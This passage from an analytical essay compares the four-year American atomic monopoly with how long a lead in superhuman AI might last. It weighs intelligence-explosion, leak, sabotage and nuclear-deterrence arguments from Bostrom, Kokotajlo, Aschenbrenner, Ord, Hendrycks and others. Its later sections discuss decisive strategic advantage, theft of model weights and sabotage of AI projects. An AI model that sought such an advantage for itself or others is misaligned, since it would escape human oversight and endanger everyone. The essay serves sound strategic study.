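| Smyth Report | 0 to a few months | Weak: nobody has measured how much it helped to train engineers |
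| Crash priority, compared with the British effort | About 2 years | Weak: rests on one comparison |
| Proof from Hiroshima that a bomb works | Unknown, possibly years | No basis for a figure |

The table has no row for Soviet physics and heavy industry, because without them there would have been no Soviet bomb to delay. It also leaves out the physics published in 1939, because if scientists had kept fission secret, the American project would have gone differently too.

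The largest uncertainty is how much Hiroshima sped up the Soviet program. By the summer of 1945, Stalin had received years of intelligence but was still funding little more than a laboratory. If the Americans had built the bomb but never revealed it, he might have waited much longer before funding a full program, and even excellent intelligence about the design would have saved little time while he waited.

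Without espionage, the first Soviet test would most likely have come between the summer of 1950 and the end of 1951, and the monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz had forecast 1951 for a country working without stolen secrets, so their forecast may have been better than a comparison with the actual 1949 test suggests. Groves's forecast of fifteen to twenty years would still have been far too long.

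## Whether four years of monopoly gave a decisive advantage

Without spies, the Soviet Union would probably have needed another year or two to test a bomb. How much the delay would have mattered depends on what the United States could have done with the extra time, or with the four years it did have. Some writers think the United States could have used its monopoly to dominate the world and chose not to. Others think it had too few bombs during those years, or lacked the means to deliver them.

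### The view that the United States held back

*Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article that draws heavily on Bostrom's book, describes two ways the United States might have created a "singleton", a single power that nobody could challenge. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike, and carried out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used the monopoly to set up a world government strong enough to stop anyone else from making atomic weapons. The article attributes American restraint to the caution of governments, which rarely risk everything for an uncertain gain, and to the enormous human suffering, political damage and expense of a first strike.

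Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, though two years probably would not have. He offers this as a guess based on cost and invites correction. He assumes that an atomic bomb cost $25 million to make and killed about 100,000 people, and that firebombing cost about $10,000 per death, or $1 billion for the same number. Spreading the Manhattan Project's cost of about $2 billion over the 299 bombs the Americans had in 1950 adds about $7 million per bomb, which brings the total to around $32 million, about a thirtieth of the cost of firebombing. But a lower cost wins a war only if the bombers reach their targets and the enemy then gives in.

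Some people at the time wanted the United States to attack while it had the advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped develop the implosion bomb, thought war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union was inevitable and that the United States should therefore attack first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, supported preventive war at times.

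Such ideas were also common among American officers, according to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000). In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The board wanted the United States to be ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman with brackets around the paragraphs on striking first, so that he could consider them carefully. They did not argue against those paragraphs. Truman never adopted the policy, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace".

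The best-known public appeals for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff dismissed him.

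American leaders seriously discussed an attack, as these advocates show, but their advocacy is weak evidence that one would have worked. They mainly argued that waiting was dangerous because the United States could not defend itself against a Soviet atomic attack. Whether the United States could win was a separate question that depended on the forces it had available.

### Bombs, bombers and assembly crews

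Very few people knew how many bombs the United States had. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" The table lists the stockpile figures that the government later released in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, alongside the number of bombers the Air Force had modified to carry atomic bombs.

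| Year | Bombs | Combined force (thousand tons of TNT) | Modified bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | no figure |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 23 (31 December) |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 35 (1 March) |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 60 (1 December) |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 121 (mid-January) |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 225 (1 January) |

Other tables give higher numbers. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 110 bombs for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Each of its figures from 1945 to 1950 is, within rounding, halfway between two consecutive official figures. The official counts from 1946 on appear to be for the end of June, and Gartner's look like estimates for the end of December, so the two series are compatible. If the stockpile grew at a steady rate between those dates, the United States had about 190 bombs when the Soviet Union tested RDS-1.

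For most of the monopoly, the bombs were not ready to use. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held enough parts for seven bombs, but none was fully assembled. A crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble a Nagasaki-type bomb. The designs were also changing quickly. In 1950 the government retired or converted 135 weapons, equal to most of the previous year's stockpile.

The United States was also short of suitable aircraft. On 1 December 1948 it had roughly 100 bombs but only 60 aircraft that could carry them, so it could not have dropped them all in one raid. Most of these aircraft were B-29s, the propeller-driven bombers of the Second World War, or B-50s, an improved version. Several readers who replied to Christiano's post doubted that such slow aircraft could have got past Soviet jet fighters, though nobody knows how many would have got through, since no such raid was attempted.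 One reader added that the Americans could not have used every bomb at once without disarming themselves.

These figures show that the United States could not have crushed the Soviet Union soon after Hiroshima. In 1946 it had nine bombs and about two dozen aircraft to carry them. It could not have attacked dozens of cities until around the beginning of 1949, about eight months before the monopoly ended.

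### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

The American armed forces studied such an attack while they still had the monopoly. In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked for an assessment of Trojan, the war plan then in force. Trojan opened with atomic attacks on 70 urban areas over about 30 days. Six officers, two from each service, delivered their findings the following May. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, concluded that:

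- The attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer especially badly.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be injured.
- The Soviet government would not surrender or lose much of its control over the population, and most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight.
- The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel and equipment would gradually weaken it afterwards.

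The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs were studying delivery separately. Its damage estimate was therefore close to a best case for the Americans. The plan covered 70 target areas, but the United States had only 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, so it could not have carried out the plan then.

Soviet experience supports the committee's doubts about surrender. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggests that even the few bombs of the first year could have led to American domination. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from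 the atomic offensive. But those losses came over four years rather than the one month of the offensive, and the Soviet people were fighting an invader.

The Joint Chiefs accepted the committee's conclusions in general but thought it had understated some of the damage. They pointed out that the attack would hit vital industries much harder than the average, and that so much destruction in so short a time would slow recovery. They also regarded the conclusions about morale as informed opinion. Even the committee called atomic weapons the only means of rapidly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort and saw great advantages in using them early.

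Military planners acted on these findings. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes Offtackle, the emergency war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949. The Chiefs expected that strategic bombing would not stop a Soviet offensive. The Western allies would lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945. By 1950 Soviet planners seem to have imagined the war in much the same way. They strengthened their air defences and reorganized their ground forces for large offensives. The Soviet army had given them a way to offset the American bomb long before they had their own.

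This evidence covers only the opening month of a war. The Americans built 123 bombs in 1949 and 264 in 1950, so they could have kept attacking for years while the Soviets had few or none to reply with. They might well have won in the end, but they would have had to give up Western Europe to occupation and then invade it again, which is far from the quick and easy victory that the term "decisive advantage" suggests.

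### Having a lead, being able to use it and being willing to

The two positions are easier to compare if we separate three things that people often conflate: whether a country has a lead in a technology, whether it can achieve much with that lead, and whether it is willing to use it.

The United States could destroy a few cities from July 1945, when its lead began, and dozens from about the beginning of 1949. It probably could not have subdued the Soviet Union at any point during the monopoly, at least not without a long war. In September 1948 Truman approved a policy requiring the United States to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war, but he was not willing to start one.

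*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two national security researchers, attributes the restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints. That explanation is hard to test for the monopoly years, because leaders who expect an attack to fail will refuse to launch it whatever their principles. The Korean War is a better test. By then the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful, yet Truman never seriously considered using one in Korea. Holloway gives practical reasons, including poor targets, the risk of a wider war and opposition from allies, but also reports that Truman did not want to use such a terrible weapon again. American restraint therefore continued after at least some of the weakness that could explain it had gone.

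Defenders of Christiano's view can reply that the United States only had to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, by threats or by destroying its nuclear plants, and did not need to conquer it. This is the strongest version of the argument, because a country that keeps its monopoly can go on building up its arsenal until nobody can resist it. But Stalin could respond to threats by threatening Western Europe, and the Americans knew too little about the plants to be sure of hitting them. In July 1949 their analysts were still unsure what kind of reactor the Soviets were using.

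The wrong forecasts also made the lead harder to use, because a government that plans to act at the last possible moment has to know roughly when its lead will end. The CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. An official who believed that had little reason to press for an ultimatum in 1948, when waiting would give the United States hundreds more bombs.

### What the monopoly did and did not obtain

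The United States tried to turn its monopoly into a lasting international arrangement. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations agency take control of atomic energy. The United States would eventually give up its bombs, and the permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. Dialogue Review attributes the plan's failure to Stalin's realization that the United States and its allies could easily outvote him. It mistakenly mentions his Warsaw Pact allies, since that alliance dates from 1955, but the Soviet Union was in a minority. Baruch's plan was a mild form of the world government that Bostrom describes, and the monopoly was not enough to make Stalin accept it.

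The bomb also did not make Stalin more flexible about Europe. American officials had hoped it would when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Holloway explains that Stalin feared this kind of pressure and adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness", refusing concessions so as not to look weak. Over the next three years, communist governments tightened their hold on Poland and Hungary, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

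The monopoly also did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948. The next month Truman sent B-29s to Europe to signal that the United States might defend Western Europe with atomic weapons, although the Air Force had not modified these aircraft to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after a Western airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year. The airlift is enough to explain why he gave up, though some American officials concluded that atomic diplomacy had worked. The bomb may still have helped by discouraging the Soviets from shooting down the transport aircraft.

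The clearest gain was American confidence. Holloway argues that the bomb made the United States more willing to promise to defend others, above all in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. In his view, it also made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, and US-Soviet relations became more tense than they would otherwise have been.

American policy also depended on the monopoly lasting. In the foreword to Shamberg's history, the Air Force economist Raymond Franck writes that officials first imagined containment, the policy of resisting Soviet expansion, as a period of watchful restraint lasting perhaps 15 years, and assumed that the Soviets were about a decade away from a usable nuclear force. With the bomb in reserve, the United States could rely mainly on diplomacy, economic aid and limited military action. In this sense, Washington did use its monopoly continually,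 as a substitute for a large army in Europe.

### After the Soviet test

The end of the monopoly affected American policy within months. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. The first full test of the new weapon, on 1 November 1952, released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT, slightly more than all 299 bombs in the 1950 stockpile combined. As with the atomic bomb, the Americans did not use their three-year lead in this weapon to attack.

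Truman also asked for a study of what the Soviet test meant, which a team led by Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote between February and April 1950. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. The study, also called NSC-68, warned that the Soviets could mount a surprise atomic attack on American territory within four or five years. It called for a rapid build-up of all armed forces and extended containment to communist movements worldwide. The cost seemed unrealistic until North Korea invaded the South in June. The defence budget then tripled between 1950 and 1953.

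The timing suggests that the Soviet bomb may have helped cause that invasion, but this is disputed. Stalin refused to support an attack while the Americans had a monopoly, and agreed on 30 January 1950, five months after it ended. But on 24 September 1949, the day after Truman announced the Soviet test, the Politburo had again told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, not to attack. When Kim visited Moscow in the spring of 1950, Stalin explained his change of mind by saying that the Chinese communists, who had just won their civil war, could now pay more attention to Korea.

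Holloway therefore thinks the Chinese revolution mattered more than the bomb. He adds that the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its second bomb only on 1 November and for its third on 28 December. His source is the record of a meeting on 22 October, so these were probably planned dates, but they show how small the arsenal was. But according to a Soviet summary of the spring talks, Stalin mentioned the Soviet bomb as one reason the Americans might stay out. Later that year, Chinese leaders who favoured entering the war argued that their alliance with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would deter an American atomic attack. The bomb was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for Stalin's decision, though it may have made a risky plan look somewhat safer.

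### When the window closed

The American advantage in numbers remained very large after the first Soviet test. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reproduces estimates by the nuclear specialists Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who put the Soviet stockpile at about 5 bombs in 1950, 25 in 1951, 50 in 1952 and 120 in 1953. Online discussions sometimes give 300 to 400 for 1953. The United States had 438 bombs in 1951 and 1,169 in 1953.

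When the American window closed therefore depends on what a rival had to do to close it.

| What closed the window | Date | Years after Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| The first Soviet test | 29 August 1949 | 4 |
| Soviet ability to reach the United States on one-way flights | by mid-1950 | 5 |
| A first usable stockpile, taken as about 25 bombs | end of 1951 | 6½ |
| A force of bombers able to strike the United States and return | 1956 | about 11 |

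The date for a usable stockpile is the least certain, because it depends on the target. Twenty-five bombs could have devastated several Western European capitals and the American air bases in Britain, but a raid on the United States with so few would have been close to suicidal. By the end of 1956 the Soviet Union had about 40 intercontinental bombers, which could carry a total of about 120 bombs. NSC-68 predicted that the Soviet Union would be capable of a surprise attack by 1954 or 1955, which was only slightly early by this measure.

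The officials who designed containment assumed in the late 1940s that a Soviet nuclear force was about a decade away. If they meant a force that could strike the United States, they were nearly right, even though the first Soviet test came years before they expected it.

The United States was better able to destroy the Soviet Union in the early 1950s than at any time during its monopoly. It had 50 atomic bombs in 1948, when the Soviets had none, and 841 in 1952, when they had about 50. But by then an American president also had to expect atomic bombs to fall on London or Paris in return. For much of the monopoly the United States had too few bombs to exploit its lead, and by the time it had enough, the Soviets were beginning to be able to retaliate. It could have attacked on a large scale without fear of atomic retaliation, if ever, only from about the beginning of 1949 until the Soviets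 had their first few bombs in 1950. The Harmon committee's findings suggest that even then an attack would have started a long war.

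## Opposing views of how long a superhuman AI lead would last

In the late 1940s the United States was four years ahead of the Soviet Union, but it built bombs too slowly to gain much from its lead. People who expect more from a lead in superhuman AI usually argue that AI systems doing the research could make decades of ordinary progress in a few months. Others reply that the leader's ideas would leak, that rivals would sabotage its data centres, that nuclear weapons would limit what it could gain, or that AI is too unlike a bomb for the comparison to help. Several of these views can be true together, because some writers are estimating how long a lead would last and others what it could achieve.

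### Research that speeds itself up

Nick Bostrom's case for a decisive lead depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the design of AI and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) associates Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a scenario in which one project builds one AI, which goes through the explosion alone and gains a decisive strategic advantage. A short lead would be enough if the explosion ended before any rival could start its own.

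Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Together they would supply as much raw labour as a million human researchers. The authors suppose that this speeds up progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. A tenfold speedup leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to finish or for chips to run them on.

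Some people in the industry have expected a lead in AI to be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch to investors in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Faster research does not by itself make a lead permanent. If the follower goes through the same acceleration six months later, it stays six months behind. The gap in capability widens while research is speeding up and narrows when it slows down. The leader stays ahead for good only if it uses its period of greatest advantage to stop the follower, or if the follower lacks something it needs, such as chips.

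### A decisive lead without an explosion

Many people doubt that one project could out-innovate the rest of the world. They expect a slow or "soft" takeoff, in which AI improves steadily across many companies and countries. Kokotajlo argues that a decisive lead is possible even in a slow takeoff. He starts from Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

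To work out how long a lead would have to be, he uses the Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. His examples include the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910, and the iron-hulled steamships that made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If 30 years was enough then, three years would be enough in a world moving 10 times faster, and about four months in one moving 100 times faster.

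He then explains how one project could get that far ahead without producing more ideas than everyone else combined. Each project can use everything others publish, plus its own secret discoveries. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world publishes 100 innovations a year, while the leading project keeps 12 a year secret and the second keeps 10. After five years the leader has 560 innovations and the second project has 550. The rest of the world has produced far more than either project, but nobody else can use the 60 that the leader has kept secret.

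One weakness of the model is that the second project, which gains 110 innovations a year, could make up the missing 10 in about a month. Hoarding produces a lead of years only if the leader discovers a large share of everything worth knowing, or if its secrets speed up its own research. Kokotajlo expects the secrets to speed up research. He puts the chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage in Christiano's world at 30 per cent or more, but says he is not very confident.

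One step in his argument overstates the value of a six-month lead. In his scenario the leader is a year ahead, and spying and leaks cut this to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that speed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. It reaches his threshold of 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), using the Gulf War of 1991. By his figures, the American-led coalition had 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, which implies that AI would make military research roughly 7 to 30 times faster.

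Aschenbrenner's claim about leads of months is more conditional, since it depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from much better ones. The leader might not even have to build new weapons in that time, since it could use superhuman hacking to shut down its rival's forces.

### A six-month lead in numbers

To compare these claims with the claim that ideas leak, suppose a rival is L months behind the leader and research runs s times as fast as it does today. Without leaks, the leader is ahead by s × L months of progress at today's speed. With a six-month lag and research running ten times as fast, that is 60 months, or five years.

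Now suppose that every idea reaches the rival after ℓ months. The rival can't be missing any idea older than that, so

gap in ideas = s × L or s × ℓ, whichever is smaller.

If ideas leak after two months, the gap is at most 20 months of ordinary progress, however long the original lag was. The table applies the formula to leaks after two months and after two years. Its last row assumes that the AI leader's rivals lag by as long as the American atomic monopoly lasted.

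| Lag | Speed of research | Gap without leaks | Leaks after 2 months | Leaks after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | as today | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 10 times | 5 years | 20 months | 5 years |
| 6 months | 100 times | 50 years | 16 years 8 months | 50 years |
| 49 months | 10 times | 40 years 10 months | 20 months | 20 years |

Leaks therefore shorten a lead only if they reach the rival before it makes the same discoveries itself. An idea that leaks after two years doesn't help a rival that would have found it in six months.

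The table also assumes that leaks take as many months as before even when research runs faster. Kokotajlo defends this assumption by arguing that researchers will still be human and will still work in companies and governments with much the same computer networks, so spying should not speed up 10 or 100 times just because research does. He admits that AI could make spying either easier or harder. If AI agents did the stealing and leaks also sped up tenfold, an idea would leak in about six days, and the gap would fall from 20 months to two.

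A rival also needs time to put a leaked idea to use. If ideas leak after two months and the rival needs another three to turn each one into a working system, it is five months behind. At ten times the usual speed, that is equivalent to 50 months of ordinary progress. In the atomic case, the second delay was much longer than the first, as the Soviet Union took almost four years to turn what it had learned into a working implosion bomb.

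### Whether secrets would hold

Ord thinks a lead would be short. He estimates that even if an AI project had security as tight as that at Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The lower figure matches how quickly the MAUD report leaked. British physicists finished it in July 1941, and a Soviet agent summarized it for Moscow in September.

The upper end of Ord's range is too low for at least one important idea. American scientists worked out in May 1940 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and by Ord's dates the Soviets learned this from spies 34 months later, in March 1943. His range is best read as an informed guess about typical secrets.

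Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and it had an existing network of agents and many sympathizers in Western universities. The British and Americans did surprisingly little spying on the German programme, even though they feared it. Ord replies that other beliefs could motivate spies as communism did, such as the belief that technology should be open to everyone. He also thinks a company in peacetime would find it harder to keep secrets than an army did in wartime.

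Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from the same history, because the Soviets had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He is right about the bomb, as Ord is about the ideas, so which view is the better guide to AI depends on whether a rival that had the ideas would still have to wait for something else, as the Soviets did for plutonium.

Kokotajlo also considers the British, who passed laws to keep their early industrial technology at home but failed because spies and businessmen smuggled out blueprints and skills. He thinks an AI project could keep its secrets better, since an entire economy leaks much more than a single organization. He expects investors or governments to support the leading project for years without requiring it to sell its discoveries, which would also spread them to others.

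In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that any project could keep out a determined state. Spies can bribe or blackmail employees, and some researchers may leak because they object to the project. Stricter security also has drawbacks. Cutting computers off from the internet and watching staff closely could deter the best researchers, and putting everything in one protected place would make the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

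Aschenbrenner largely agrees with Ord about the danger. He wrote in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their most important algorithms, which would wipe out the American lead. He concludes that the companies should lock down their laboratories, so he and Ord disagree mainly about whether better security would work.

The length of the lead also affects safety. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead long enough that it could, for example, pause for six months to check that its systems are under control. He thinks a country only two months ahead would have no margin for this. Ord expects so little lead time that he advises researchers to work on safety alongside capabilities, rather than leaving it until powerful AI is close.

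### What corresponds to uranium, and what has no counterpart

The table matches the main prerequisites for an atomic bomb to their closest equivalents in AI.

| Atomic bomb | AI | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, reactors and separation plants | Compute | Chips are reusable, and better algorithms reduce the number needed |
| Bomb design | Algorithms | A better algorithm can also speed up later research |
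| Engineers' practical skill | Research judgment, such as knowing which experiments to run | AI systems may come to supply the judgment |
| Proof from Hiroshima that a bomb works | Public demonstration of a new ability | A developer can use a new ability in secret |
| No counterpart | Model weights | Weights are the finished product, and copying them costs almost nothing |

Compute is the part of AI most like uranium because it is physical, expensive and concentrated in a few places. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. They report that leading AI companies spend the vast majority of their money on compute, much as the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on fissile material. They also cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests.

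Algorithms correspond to bomb design because both are information that a spy can steal. Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and thinks the American advantage in them could become worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. This doesn't necessarily contradict the correlation with compute, since the companies with the most chips often have the best algorithms too, and part of the correlation could be due to those algorithms.

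Research judgment is harder to steal than algorithms or weights. Igor Kurchatov could use stolen American documents because he knew which problems to give his colleagues. A rival would need similar judgment to improve on a stolen algorithm, unless it also stole an AI system that had such judgment.

The Soviets could steal a bomb design, but they still had to make the plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself and can skip the training run. Even a stolen bomb would be only one bomb, while the thief can run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow. Hatz's review cites an analysis of compute by Sastry and colleagues that identifies the release of trained weights as a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. It also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

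In Aschenbrenner's worst case, a rival steals an AI that can do AI research. The rival could then start its own intelligence explosion, and might go through it faster if it took fewer precautions.

Stealing the leader's weights would not close the gap for good if the rival had less compute. Suppose the theft brings the rival level, but it has only enough chips to run research at five times today's speed, while the leader can run it at ten times. Each month the leader gains another five months of progress at today's speed, so after half a year it is 30 months ahead. To keep up, the rival has to go on stealing or get more chips. Compute would then determine how long the rival lagged, as fissile material largely did for the Soviet Union.

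### Whether rivals would wait

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival would try to stop the leader rather than catch up by research or theft. A state close to superintelligence might soon dominate its rivals, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, and other states would have reason to prevent both. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

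"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly drastic measures that a rival could take against an AI project. The rival would begin with espionage. It could then sabotage the project secretly, for instance by bribing an insider to tamper with training data or by making chips fail more often. The results of training are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so the developer might mistake the sabotage for bad luck. The rival could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

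The leader would find it hard to protect its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defence can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting data centres above ground. Building underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a state would not get far enough ahead for the length of its lead to matter, because its rivals would attack first or it would hold back for fear of an attack.

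Atomic history gives this view some support. The Allies sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project for years and chose to copy it. However, it was an American ally for most of that time and had no means of striking Oak Ridge or Hanford, whereas a rival in AI could use cyberattacks.

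Deterrence by sabotage also requires each side to know how close the other is to superintelligence, but the Modern War Institute expects people to recognize superintelligence only gradually, perhaps well after it has arrived. A state might attack needlessly if it overestimates its rival's progress, or wait too long if it underestimates it. The CIA's record in the 1940s suggests either error is quite possible.

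Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of sabotage depends partly on how easily rivals can steal the leader's work. Rivals who can steal it keep pace and have less need to attack, so better security, which Aschenbrenner wants in order to preserve the American lead, could make war more likely. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war, and they see a problem with each. Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence would mean, but that would remove the reason to race. The state could hide its progress, but this is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or its rivals could believe that they might win, but then the leader would have no margin for safety.

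### What nuclear weapons would prevent

A leader in AI would face a limit that the United States did not face in 1946, because its main rivals already have nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, make this argument in an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025.

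They start from the idea of a second strike, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. A state with this ability can resist coercion on anything it cares about enough, however far behind it is in other ways. Winter-Levy's example is Russia. The American economy is about 15 times larger and American conventional forces are far stronger, but Washington still has limited influence over Moscow.

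To remove this limit, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down the missiles fired in reply. Submarines are the hardest target. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous.

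A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99 per cent each, it would miss at least one about one time in ten. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation against the real targets, so it would have to rely on untested estimates.

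Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, the leading state has an advantage until its rival catches up. Some ways to adapt are cheap, such as building decoys, putting netting over roads or using faster vehicles for mobile missiles. Much of what an attacker would need, such as missile defences or sensors across the ocean, would also be visible, which would give the rival time to respond. Better analysis of intelligence that a state already collects would not be visible, so it could give that state a temporary advantage without the rival knowing.

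The Modern War Institute likewise expects AI to help states find their rivals' weapons and also hide their own, for example with underwater drones that imitate submarines. It concludes that any decisive lead in this contest may be "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time".

Aschenbrenner rejects the limit. He thinks superintelligence could find even the quietest submarines, and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces before anyone noticed. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case based on cost. In its illustration, a missile today might cost $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it $10 million, so the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the side building interceptors would have the advantage instead.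 Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, enough for a leader to afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

A tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence, the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and administration make up about half to 70 per cent of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, the cost of making the rockets and providing launches would also have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect this. For example, a device that helps satellites find their orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand, and design and testing make up most of the difference.

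The construction schedule matters more for the length of a lead. The leader in Pimpale's scenario needs years to build its satellites and interceptors, so a lead of months would help only if the rival stayed behind the whole time. Pimpale accepts that a rival could build more weapons or sabotage the leader's AI, but thinks sabotage would work only if it came early. A lead of months could undermine deterrence only through a quicker method, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack on command networks the most plausible one. Such an attack would be as hard to test in advance as a nuclear strike.

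Even a failed attempt to gain such an advantage could be dangerous. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack are more likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a crisis at machine speed. A rival that feared its weapons would be destroyed might give computers a larger role in deciding whether to launch them.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. A leader with "subnuclear dominance" can defeat its rivals in most areas but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, while one with a "strategic monopoly" no longer does. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly doubt that a leader could gain a strategic monopoly. It could still become much richer and win conventional wars, though Winter-Levy adds that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology.

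### Whether the comparison with the bomb misleads

Horowitz and Kahn object to the whole comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, and that most of its uses will be commercial.

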